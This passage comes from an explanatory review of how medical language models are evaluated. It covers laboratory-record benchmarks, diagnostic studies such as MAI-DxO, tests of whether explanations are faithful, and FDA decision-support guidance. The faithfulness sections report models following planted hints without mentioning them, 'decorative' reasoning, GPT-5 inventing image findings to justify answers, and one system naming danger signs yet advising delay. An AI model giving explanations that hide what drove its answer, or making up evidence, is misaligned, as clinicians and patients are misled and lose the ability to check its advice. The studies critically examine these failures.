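| Standard scenarios | 852 | A stated question and only the facts it needs | 0.292 to 0.658 |
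| Laboratory records | 365 | A complete laboratory report, with no problem stated | 0.182 to 0.447 |

The standard scenarios test application and the laboratory records test activation. Eight of the ten systems were general models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, were medical systems.

The best system answered only seven more guideline knowledge questions correctly than the worst. Scores differed much more on the other levels, and the rankings changed. Baichuan-M4 led the standard scenarios with 0.658 and came second on records with 0.374. OpenEvidence came seventh on the standard scenarios (0.363) but led on records (0.447). It was the only system that did clearly better on records than on the standard scenarios. Eight did worse, and one scored about the same.

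#### How a reply earns points

Physicians divided each expected reply into separate criteria and gave each one points according to its clinical importance. An LLM, gpt-oss-120b, then decided which criteria a reply met. A reply with a dangerous error from a set list, such as altering a test result or treating a missing test as if someone had done it, earned nothing for the whole item:

score = points from replies without a dangerous error / all available points

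Suppose three items are worth 20 points each, and a model's replies earn 10, 6 and 14. If the third reply contains a dangerous error, the score is (10 + 6 + 0) / 60 = 0.27 instead of 0.50. In practice, this rule probably lowered the models' scores only slightly, because they incurred about 4.5% of the possible penalty points on the laboratory records.

The scores for each step of the work on records are more informative than the totals:

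| Step | Criteria | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant information | 390 | 0.770 | 0.583 to 0.880 |
| Calculate an index or corrected value | 281 | 0.392 | 0.191 to 0.624 |
| Match the results to published evidence | 734 | 0.165 | 0.090 to 0.344 |
| Apply the evidence to the patient | 360 | 0.366 | 0.207 to 0.702 |
| Recommend next steps | 512 | 0.160 | 0.082 to 0.246 |

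The models usually found the relevant abnormal results in reports that also contained irrelevant ones. They were much worse at interpreting the relevant results together, and they rarely gave the recommendations the physicians wanted.

Scores also varied widely by disease. Every system scored at least 0.667 on acute pancreatitis, which a single very high enzyme level often indicates. On one pattern of liver injury caused by medicines, scores ranged from 0.050 to 0.658. Each disease had only a few items, so these figures are rough.

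#### Reasons for caution about the low scores

Scores fell from 0.98 on guideline knowledge to about 0.3 on records, but the two levels are graded differently, so the drop doesn't measure how much harder it is to use a patient's data. A model gets full marks at the first level by picking the right option, while on a laboratory record it has to write everything on the physicians' list without seeing the list. No doctors took the test, and a good doctor's brief, correct reply might also earn only a third of the points.

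The evidence-matching step was especially strict. To earn points, a reply had to include the medical rule and a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline, although the models were prompted only to interpret the case. A model could reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose these points. This evidently happened often, because every model scored higher on applying the evidence than on matching it.

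If every criterion in the table counted equally, the average score would be about 0.33 across all five steps and about 0.40 without the evidence-matching step. This rough calculation suggests that the requirement for a source explains some of the low scores on records, but probably not most of them.

The low score for recommendations is harder to explain. Someone who asks for an interpretation may not expect a plan, and some replies may have suggested sensible steps that weren't on the list. Still, a doctor who showed a colleague a worrying report would expect to be told if the patient needed another test.

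Longer replies also scored higher. The researchers asked two of the models for concise, ordinary and detailed replies, and the score rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. OpenEvidence's replies to the laboratory records averaged 2,178 characters, compared with 1,217 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adjusting for length reduced OpenEvidence's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 0.134 to 0.083 but did not change the order of the ten systems on records.

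The automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments. Agreement fell to 85% on whether a reply had applied the evidence correctly, and the physicians also disagreed with each other most on this question. All the judged replies came from one model.

The study's materials were all in Chinese, and a reply that followed an equivalent international guideline may not have earned credit. The gap between finding abnormal results and acting on them might be smaller in other languages. That gap is still the study's most useful result, because the same models read the same reports at every step.

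### Real hospital cases in 2024

In Med Evidence Bench, the model receives the whole laboratory report at once and can't request anything else. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which the model had to request most of the facts. The test used the records of 2,400 people who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with abdominal pain. Each patient had one of four conditions: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, an inflamed pancreas (pancreatitis) or inflamed pouches in the bowel wall (diverticulitis).

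The model started with the history of the patient's illness. It could then ask for a physical examination, laboratory tests or scans, and it received the results from the real record. In a second version of the test, it received all the relevant results at the start.

The rules for using the data didn't allow the researchers to send it to companies such as OpenAI, so they tested open models based on Llama 2, which are now very old.

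| Correct diagnoses (%) | All facts supplied | Model requests the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 |
| Open Assistant | 67.8 | 54.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 |

Each model lost 11 to 13 points when it had to gather the facts, partly because the models often failed to ask for them. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients. Open Assistant ordered pancreatic enzyme tests for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis and correctly diagnosed 44.1% of them.

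But even with all the information, the models diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors did. Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full set of facts. The German doctors averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The five models in this comparison scored 16 to 25 percentage points below the doctors' average.

Giving the models more patient information often made them less accurate. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher when it was given only the history and laboratory results than when it was given everything. On inflamed gallbladders, its accuracy was 18.5 points higher with only the history and scan reports. A doctor could hardly use this, because choosing the most helpful test to show the model requires already suspecting the right disease.

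The order of the facts also affected accuracy. When Hager and colleagues rearranged the physical examination, laboratory results and scans without changing their content, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 points. The best order was different for each disease.

Some of these failures were basic. The researchers gave the models a test result with its normal range and asked whether the result was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones. Unsurprisingly, then, removing all the normal results from the record generally improved the models' diagnoses.

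Models have clearly improved at this since then, judging by how often the 2026 systems identified the important results in Med Evidence Bench. But Feng, Lu and colleagues still found sensitivity to order in much newer models, although they used a different kind of test.

### Newer models on hospital records

Two studies from 2026 show how much performance has changed. Their results appear in a supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine. In the first, Ferber and colleagues built a system from GPT-4o and o1-preview and tested it in a simulated hospital record system. The 574 cases covered eight diagnoses and came from the Boston database that Hager's team had used. On the 311 cases that physicians also attempted, the system was right 87.8% of the time and the physicians 78.1%.

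The system requested 53.5% of the procedures that the researchers considered relevant, and the physicians requested 38.3%. Both made the correct diagnosis at much higher rates than these, so many of the procedures can't have been essential for the diagnosis. A low score for ordering tests therefore doesn't always mean that a model missed something important.

The patients' answers in this study came from discharge summaries. Hospital staff write these at the end of a stay, when they usually know the diagnosis, so the facts in them are probably clearer than what a patient would say on arrival.

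In the second study, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real emergency cases at Beth Israel, giving the model only text. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the researchers graded the diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission. At triage, when doctors know least, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the physicians, a difference of nine patients.

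These results are good evidence that LLMs can diagnose more than tidy exam cases, but they are weaker evidence about decisions after the diagnosis. In the same supplement, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises a study of 31 LLMs on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The worst models gave advice that could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's exam scores predicted its safety only moderately well.

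#### Several days in hospital

In *ClinicalMC*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on whole hospital stays, using 1,275 Chinese hospital records and 5,804 English case reports, in which the patient's condition changed several times. At each stage, the model had to recommend tests, assess the patient and plan treatment. After the last stage, it gave a final diagnosis.

| English cases (%) | Doctors' first tests that the model also requested | Overlap with the first treatment plan | Final diagnosis score |
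|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.7 | 11.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.2 | 13.2 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.7 | 11.0 | 69.6 |
| Apollo2-7B (medical) | 72.8 | 5.4 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o mini had the best final diagnoses in this table but requested fewer than a fifth of the tests that the patients' doctors had ordered. The final diagnosis was the easier task because by then the model had the entire record of the stay, including earlier assessments and treatments. For example, a note that a patient improved on tuberculosis drugs suggests the diagnosis.

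A model that ordered every available test would score 100% on the measure of test requests, since unnecessary tests carried no penalty. This might explain the high score of Apollo2-7B, a small medical model. The measure also gave no credit for choosing a different, equally good test.

The treatment score is the number of treatments on both the doctor's and the model's lists, divided by the number on either list. If the doctor chose treatments A, B and C and the model chose B, C and D, the score is 2/4, or 50%. Scores of 5% to 13% are very low even by this strict measure. People averaged 87.5% over all the tasks on the English cases, against less than 50% for the models, so the tasks were not impossible.

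### Lists of possible diagnoses

A model can reach the right final diagnosis without handling the early part of the case well. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested this on 21 general LLMs, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Grok 4 and GPT-5, using 29 published cases. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes the study, which appeared in JAMA Network Open in 2026.

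The models first received basics such as the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then examination findings and laboratory results. Medical students graded the models' replies at each stage.

Every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it was given all the facts. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

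The list matters because it determines what a doctor looks for. If chlamydia isn't on the list for the man with painful urination, nobody will order the test that detects it. In this study, however, the model received the next findings regardless of what it had written, so a poor list had no consequences for the final diagnosis. On a ward, it might have.

The 80% figure also depends heavily on the grading. Suppose a good list contains six conditions, and a reply fails if it leaves out even one. If a model has an independent 75% chance of naming each condition, the chance of a complete list is only:

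0.75⁶ ≈ 18%

This model would fail 82% of the time even though it named three quarters of the conditions. A doctor would still find such a list useful, especially if it included the dangerous conditions.

The overall scores suggest that the models' lists of possible diagnoses were often partly right. A measure called PrIME-LLM combines scores for listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, reaching a final diagnosis and managing treatment. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored highest, at 78%. A model that scored 20% for its lists and 100% for everything else would have a plain average of 80%, but its PrIME-LLM score would be lower because the measure penalizes uneven abilities. A score of 78% would therefore be difficult to reach unless the lists received partial credit.

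The cases had also been published, so the models may have seen some of them in training. That could have raised the final scores more than the early ones, because a known case is much easier to recognize from the full set of findings than from a patient's age and symptoms. The results fit the view that models are weaker at the start of a case, but 80% is probably a poor measure of how much weaker.

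### A system that asks questions and orders tests

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) seems to contradict this. In a study published in Science in October 2026, it started with only a short description of each patient and had to find the rest of the information. It gave the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

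The method comes from Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the study's preprint. Each case begins with two or three sentences, such as a patient's age, main symptoms and one or two findings. The system under test can then do one of three things at each turn:

- ask about the patient's history or examination
- order specific tests
- commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case

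A second LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case and answers the requests. It refuses vague ones and does not interpret results. A third LLM, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that any mistake is too small to change the patient's care much.

MAI-DxO itself is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play five doctors:

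| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests and rejects expensive ones that would add little |
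| Dr. Checklist | Checks the names of the tests and the consistency of the reasoning |

After a debate, the panel agrees on the next step. It gives a diagnosis only when its confidence is above a set threshold.

字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the Science paper, describes one of the cases. For months, a patient had suffered from weak legs, falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. Used alone, GPT-5 pursued a nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach bypass surgery and ate little fruit, ordered a blood test for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

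Some invented numbers show why that was a good test to choose. Suppose the panel thinks a nerve disease is 70% likely and scurvy 30% likely. Very low vitamin C occurs in 95% of patients with scurvy and 5% of those with the nerve disease. If the result is very low, the probability of scurvy becomes:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

Even an expensive scan would leave the probability at 30% if it would look the same in both diseases. MAI-DxO's probabilities are only an LLM's estimates, but asking for them makes the model compare what different tests would show.

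#### The contribution of the five roles

The preprint compares MAI-DxO with the same model working alone. Both used OpenAI's o3.

| System | Correct (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

A single panel without a budget raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut the cost by 40%. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across all models was 11 points.

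The choice of model made a bigger difference. GPT-4o alone scored 49.3%, about 29 points below o3 alone with the same simple instructions. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the Science study, where GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. Stronger models accounted for much of the improvement, and the panel added to it.

In one case from the preprint, the panel helped mainly by asking about hand sanitiser, which a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO arrived at the question by considering poisons that a patient could find in a hospital, then confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

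#### Why the lists look worse than the diagnoses

A better generation of models can explain why MAI-DxO did so much better than the Llama 2 models of 2024. It can't fully explain the contrast with the Mass General Brigham study, since both studies included GPT-5. The five roles don't fully explain it either, because o3 got most of the cases right without them.

Much of the contrast probably comes from scoring. The Mass General Brigham team graded the early lists, whereas Microsoft's judge graded only the final diagnosis. In both studies, recent models did very well on final diagnoses. MAI-DxO also keeps a list of only three conditions, but nobody graded whether that list was appropriate at the start.

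MAI-DxO's results are still evidence about the early part of a case, because it could not have solved so many cases starting from a few sentences unless its first ideas usually led to useful questions. An incomplete list may be good enough for this, since the system can add what it missed after each new result. The Mass General Brigham models might have done better under the same conditions as MAI-DxO, and MAI-DxO might have failed the students' grading.

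The automated judge doesn't seem to have inflated the scores. In the preprint, doctors regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which they thought had been graded too strictly. Memory of published cases also seems unlikely to explain the result, because the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended.

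#### The comparison with physicians

The physicians in the preprint were generalists, while in practice several specialists would usually work on cases like these. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case and could not use outside references, so that they wouldn't find the published answers. The Science study partly addressed this by letting some physicians look things up, but it still compared MAI-DxO with individuals rather than teams.

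The emergency cases seem like a fairer contest, but here too the physicians' score depends on the design. Three of the studies used patients from Beth Israel's records:

| Study | What the physicians had to do | Physicians (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Hager and colleagues | Diagnose one of four conditions from all the facts | 87.5 to 92.5 |
| Ferber and colleagues | Diagnose one of eight conditions in a simulated record system | 78.1 |
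| Microsoft's emergency cases | Start from a short summary and request the rest | 47 |

The cases and the doctors differed, but doctors are unlikely to vary this much in their ability to diagnose patients from one hospital. The first two tasks were probably much easier because they covered a narrower range of diseases and supplied more of the facts. The 47% doesn't mean that emergency doctors misdiagnose half of their patients.

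#### Answers that the gatekeeper invents

MAI-DxO and the physicians often asked for tests that the real patient had never had. At first, the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available. Nori and colleagues found that this reply gave hints, because it suggested that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. So they had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Microsoft's web page for the published benchmark, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *SDBench*, describes the same rule.

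However, the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so its invented results could be more reliable than real ones. Suppose a blood test misses a disease in 20% of patients who have it. If the gatekeeper always invents a positive result for patients with the disease, the simulated test never misses it. Two tests with that miss rate would both be positive in only 64% of real patients with the disease (0.8 × 0.8, if their errors are independent), but in all of the simulated ones.

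Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but after discussion they decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. They were looking for hints and unrequested findings, though, and a result can contain neither and still be too reliable. The physicians who took the test used the same gatekeeper, so it didn't obviously favour the AI. But it could have raised everyone's scores, especially those of test-takers who ordered many tests outside the published case.

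Because the gatekeeper invents answers, the system also never encounters missing information. If nobody had recorded the weight of the man who needs heparin, the gatekeeper would make one up, and the system would calculate a dose from it. MAI-DxO's score therefore shows that it is good at asking for facts, but not whether it recognises when it must manage without them. Hager's team and Hou's team tested this more directly by telling the model when a result did not exist.

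The hard cases also included only patients who were seriously ill or had an unusual condition. A system that suggested a rare disease for everyone would not be marked down for it, but in a clinic it would send healthy people for scans and biopsies. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can't show how often the system would give a false alarm.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. EconoTimes reports no start date. The patients' answers will be harder to use than the gatekeeper's, which are brief, accurate and in medical language. A patient may deny having drunk hand sanitiser, and if a patient has never had a vitamin C test, a laboratory will have to run one before there is a result.

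## Whether an explanation shows which facts were used

A model's explanation shows whether it used the patient's facts only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. MAI-DxO writes out a debate among its five roles before each test, and an ordinary chatbot will explain almost any answer on request. Advice to clinicians usually includes checking such reasons before acting on a recommendation.

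Reasoning that an LLM writes before its answer can influence that answer, because the model computes each token from the text so far. An explanation written after the answer can't have affected it, though it may still correctly describe what influenced the answer.

### Faithful, plausible and medically correct

An explanation is faithful if it names what drove the answer. It is plausible if it convinces the reader, and medically correct if its facts and reasoning are right. Suppose a model diagnoses chlamydia in the man with painful urination:

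| Explanation | What drove the answer | Faithful | Medically correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells, a negative culture and unprotected sex suggest chlamydia | Those findings | Yes | Yes |
| The same text | Chlamydia is the most common cause at his age | No | Yes |
| He went to Cancun, so it must be chlamydia | The trip to Cancun | Yes | No |

A doctor can see that the Cancun explanation is poor and discount the answer, but the explanation based on the urine findings is convincing whether or not the model used those findings to reach its answer.

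An explanation can also be medically correct even when the answer is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's explanation correctly described the parrot as a red herring, but adding the parrot had changed the model's answer.

Some researchers use "faithfulness" differently. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* uses it to mean agreement with source knowledge, which is possible regardless of how the model produced the reply.

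### Removing a fact that the explanation cites

In the basic test, a tester removes or changes a fact that the explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. The tester then does the same with a fact that the explanation leaves out. If the answer changes in this second case, the explanation omitted a fact that affected it.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the facts they cited when answering 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The team then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

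Afolabi and colleagues' published figures for GPT-5 imply that removals spoiled about five answers per 100 questions and corrected about three. The team nevertheless reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and takes this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They compared the share of wrong answers that removals corrected with the share of right answers that removals spoiled, but GPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Some of the corrections might also have happened if the team had asked the same questions again without removing anything.

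*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a similar test of six mostly small models, including MedGemma 27B and GPT-4o mini. Each model named five concepts behind its answer to each of 150 MedQA questions, and removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. GPT-4o mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely test result. Removing the jaw and palate details from the question did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did.

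Three of the model's five concepts counted as used, for a score of 0.6. Two of them were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", which are the model's conclusions rather than findings in the girl. It is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the case to test them.

#### When several facts each suffice

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the missing fact. Suppose that either the urine findings or the unprotected sex would be enough for a model to diagnose chlamydia:

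| Removed from the case | Answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Chlamydia |
| Urine findings | Chlamydia |
| Unprotected sex | Chlamydia |
| Both | Tuberculosis |

If either of two facts is enough for the model to reach its answer, a tester who removes one fact at a time would count both as unused, even though the model needs at least one of them. An unchanged answer shows only that the rest of the case was enough. Exam writers usually include several clues to the same diagnosis, so even a perfectly faithful model could score low on this test. Both teams acknowledge the problem, and removing facts in groups would reduce it. The test is more informative for a fact that nothing else can replace, such as the patient's weight in the heparin question.

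This may also explain why removals in Bolla and colleagues' study changed the answer less often when it was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Easy questions probably contain more clues that are each enough to answer them, and a model that is unsure of its answer is more likely to change it by chance. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts.

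Chance could explain much of the change in answers from OpenBioLLM, the weakest model. It gave the same answer in only 73% of repeat runs of an unchanged question. If the removal runs used the same settings, about 27% of its answers would have differed with nothing removed, compared with the 28% that differed after removals. For MedGemma, the corresponding figures are 4% and 23%, so the removals probably caused most of its changes.

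### Influences that the explanation leaves out

In the second part of the test, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases.

Following the hint could be reasonable, since a person who states the answer may know it. But the explanation should then mention the hint instead of giving only clinical reasons.

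In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One made a false clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. They tested GPT-5.4 and two open models, and checked whether the models mentioned the sentence on 1,153 of the questions.

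| Result (%) | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a false claim | 63 | 43 | 21 |
| Chose it after a bare assertion | 73 | 62 | 49 |
| Reply did not mention the claim | 10 | 54 | 52 |
| Reply did not mention the assertion | 73 | 93 | 87 |

An explanation that leaves out the sentence can still be faithful, because a model that ignored the sentence has no reason to mention it. GPT-5.4 chose the option favored by a false claim in only 2% of the replies that didn't mention the claim, but it chose the option favored by a bare assertion in 61% of the replies that didn't mention the assertion.

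GPT-5.4 chose the asserted option 71 percentage points more often than usual when the assertion came from an authority, but only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis that doctors have copied from one note to the next is therefore probably riskier than a patient's mistaken claim. Some trust in a colleague's note is sensible, but readers should be able to see when the model's answer relies on it.

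The two open models nearly always mentioned the misleading sentence in the reasoning they wrote before replying. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show users the full reasoning of their leading models. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker model look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. When it read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, it caught 78% of these answers and wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected ones. When it read the visible replies, it caught at most 32% for any model. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers based the weaker model's instructions on the same data.

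### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

Written reasoning might also have no effect on the answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave edited exam questions to 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and three commercial models. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Among the open models, 72.9% of edits to a patient's age or sex, a symptom's severity or the presence of a finding neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer.

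Keeping the original answer was usually right, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found it still defensible in 98.5% of them. The criticism therefore rests on the facts the explanations left out, and a good explanation doesn't have to mention every fact. Contradicting the question, such as by writing "acute" instead of "chronic", is a clearer fault.

Xu and colleagues also edited the models' reasoning by shortening it, deleting a step or replacing a key word, then let the model continue to an answer. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. But the question was still in the prompt, so a model could have solved it without relying on the edited reasoning. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right would also cancel out in the average.

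They call reasoning "decorative" when the answer doesn't depend on it, and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what the answer depended on. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer. The finding may not apply to every model. Qwen3-8B did much better on MedQA when it reasoned first, so its reasoning must have changed many answers.

Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a model's reasoning could affect its answer without revealing what had influenced the reasoning. They took 40 pieces of reasoning in which R1-14B had reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence in the question. They removed that sentence, pasted the opening part of the reasoning below the question, and let the model finish. About the first third of the reasoning was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not when the misleading sentence had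 been a false claim, but it took almost three quarters when the sentence had been a bare assertion.

A sentence therefore influenced the reasoning without being mentioned in it. The sample was small and came from one model, and there was no comparison with ordinary reasoning, which may also reach its final answer late.

### Invented findings and ignored warnings

Some explanations are clearly unfaithful even without a removal test. In their sixth test, Gu and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote for medical image questions. Some correct answers came with false justifications, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. In some examples, the model received no image but still chose the right answer and described what the image supposedly showed.

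GPT-5 produced some of these descriptions when the team asked it to explain an answer it had already given, so the invented findings can't have led to that answer. A doctor who read only the explanation might think GPT-5 had examined the scan.

In other examples, a model misread an image and its later reasoning reinforced the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions also lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. The preprint gives examples of faulty reasoning but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how common these faults are.

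ChatGPT Health sometimes had the opposite problem, where it analyzed a case soundly but then gave unsafe advice. In one asthma scenario, it identified early warning signs of respiratory failure but advised waiting, according to Mount Sinai. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes the same mismatch across test cases.

The explanation included the warning signs, but they evidently didn't determine the advice. The requirement to choose one letter may have contributed to the error, as it did for three other models on a different asthma case. A clinician could catch this error from the reply alone because the advice contradicts the analysis, but a patient may not know that signs of respiratory failure require emergency care.

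### Mentioning a fact and using it

Some evaluations check whether a model's explanation covers the important points of a case. MedR-Bench, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying the reasoning abilities of LLMs on clinical cases* (2025), has LLMs grade the quality of written reasoning, including its completeness. Liu and Kolachalama use a simpler measure called EntQA. A program extracts medical terms from the case and from the reply, matches those with similar meaning and wording, and calculates:

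coverage = terms from the case that also appear in the reply / terms in the case

For the man with the detached retina, one correct reply scored 0.875, or seven of eight terms. It included his severe short-sightedness, the cataract surgery and the two years since then, and left out only "emergency room". Several wrong replies scored about 0.5 to 0.62. Some of these left out the two years, so the score can help a reader notice an important omission.

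But coverage measures only what a reply mentions, so it doesn't show which facts the model used. A reply could repeat all eight terms and still give an infection from the surgery as the cause. Coverage also counts every term equally, so a reply that left out the short-sightedness instead of the emergency room would still score 0.875.

Liu and Kolachalama told the models to state the answer first and then explain why each option was right or wrong, so the coverage score partly measures how fully a model restates the case after answering. Coverage rose with accuracy across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, with a correlation as high as 0.93 on one exam. Larger models tend to answer better and write fuller explanations, so the correlation doesn't show that the facts they mentioned produced their answers.

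### The FDA's review criterion

Under US law, explanations help determine which software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. One condition, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not rely primarily on them. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA regulates software that doesn't meet the conditions as a device.

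The FDA's current guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant patient information, including what is unknown. National Law Review reports that the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is.

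The guidance doesn't address AI or tools for patients, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals, so it can't apply to ChatGPT Health's advice to the public.

How unfaithful explanations affect this condition depends on whether "basis" means whatever produced the recommendation or the medical grounds for accepting it. The two can differ for an LLM. They are the same for a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations, because the rule that triggers the warning is also the reason a pharmacist can look up.

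The "basis" of a recommendation could mean whatever produced it or the medical grounds for it. Reading an LLM's explanation is not enough to review what produced the recommendation, because the experiments show that an explanation can omit a major influence. A clinician can still review the medical grounds when the explanation is unfaithful. This second meaning seems closer to the law's aim of keeping clinicians from relying mainly on the software, and it fits the FDA's recommendations, which mostly concern the patient's information and the testing of the software.

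However, checking the reasons an explanation gives does little to catch what it leaves out. For the man with the suspected lung clot, an explanation could cite his oxygen level, his weight and the correct formula but omit last week's bleeding stomach ulcer. A reviewer would approve every stated reason, and the heparin could still cause a dangerous bleed.

### What a clinician can still check

Some answers are easy to verify without knowing how the model reached them. A doctor can look up the man's weight, check how recent it is, confirm the formula and redo the multiplication. If all of these are correct, 1,500 units is the right result for that formula, even if the model memorised the number. Few recommendations are this easy to check. For example, a doctor can't calculate whether a patient with a worsening asthma attack can wait until tomorrow.

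A clinician can also judge whether the cited facts are true and whether the advice follows from them. In the radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, step-by-step explanations improved physicians' performance more than lists of possible diagnoses did. This appears to be mainly because the explanations helped physicians judge whether the model was right. To help in this way, they didn't need to show how the model actually reached its answer, because a radiologist can check a claim about a scan against the scan.

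When a decision seems to depend on one fact, the clinician can change that fact, for example by doubling the man's weight, and ask the model again. If the answer changes as it should, that is some evidence that the model uses the fact, although a single repeat can't rule out chance.

None of these checks will reveal the ulcer if the explanation doesn't mention it. To find it, the doctor has to read the record or ask the patient.

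## What happens when clinicians and patients act on the advice

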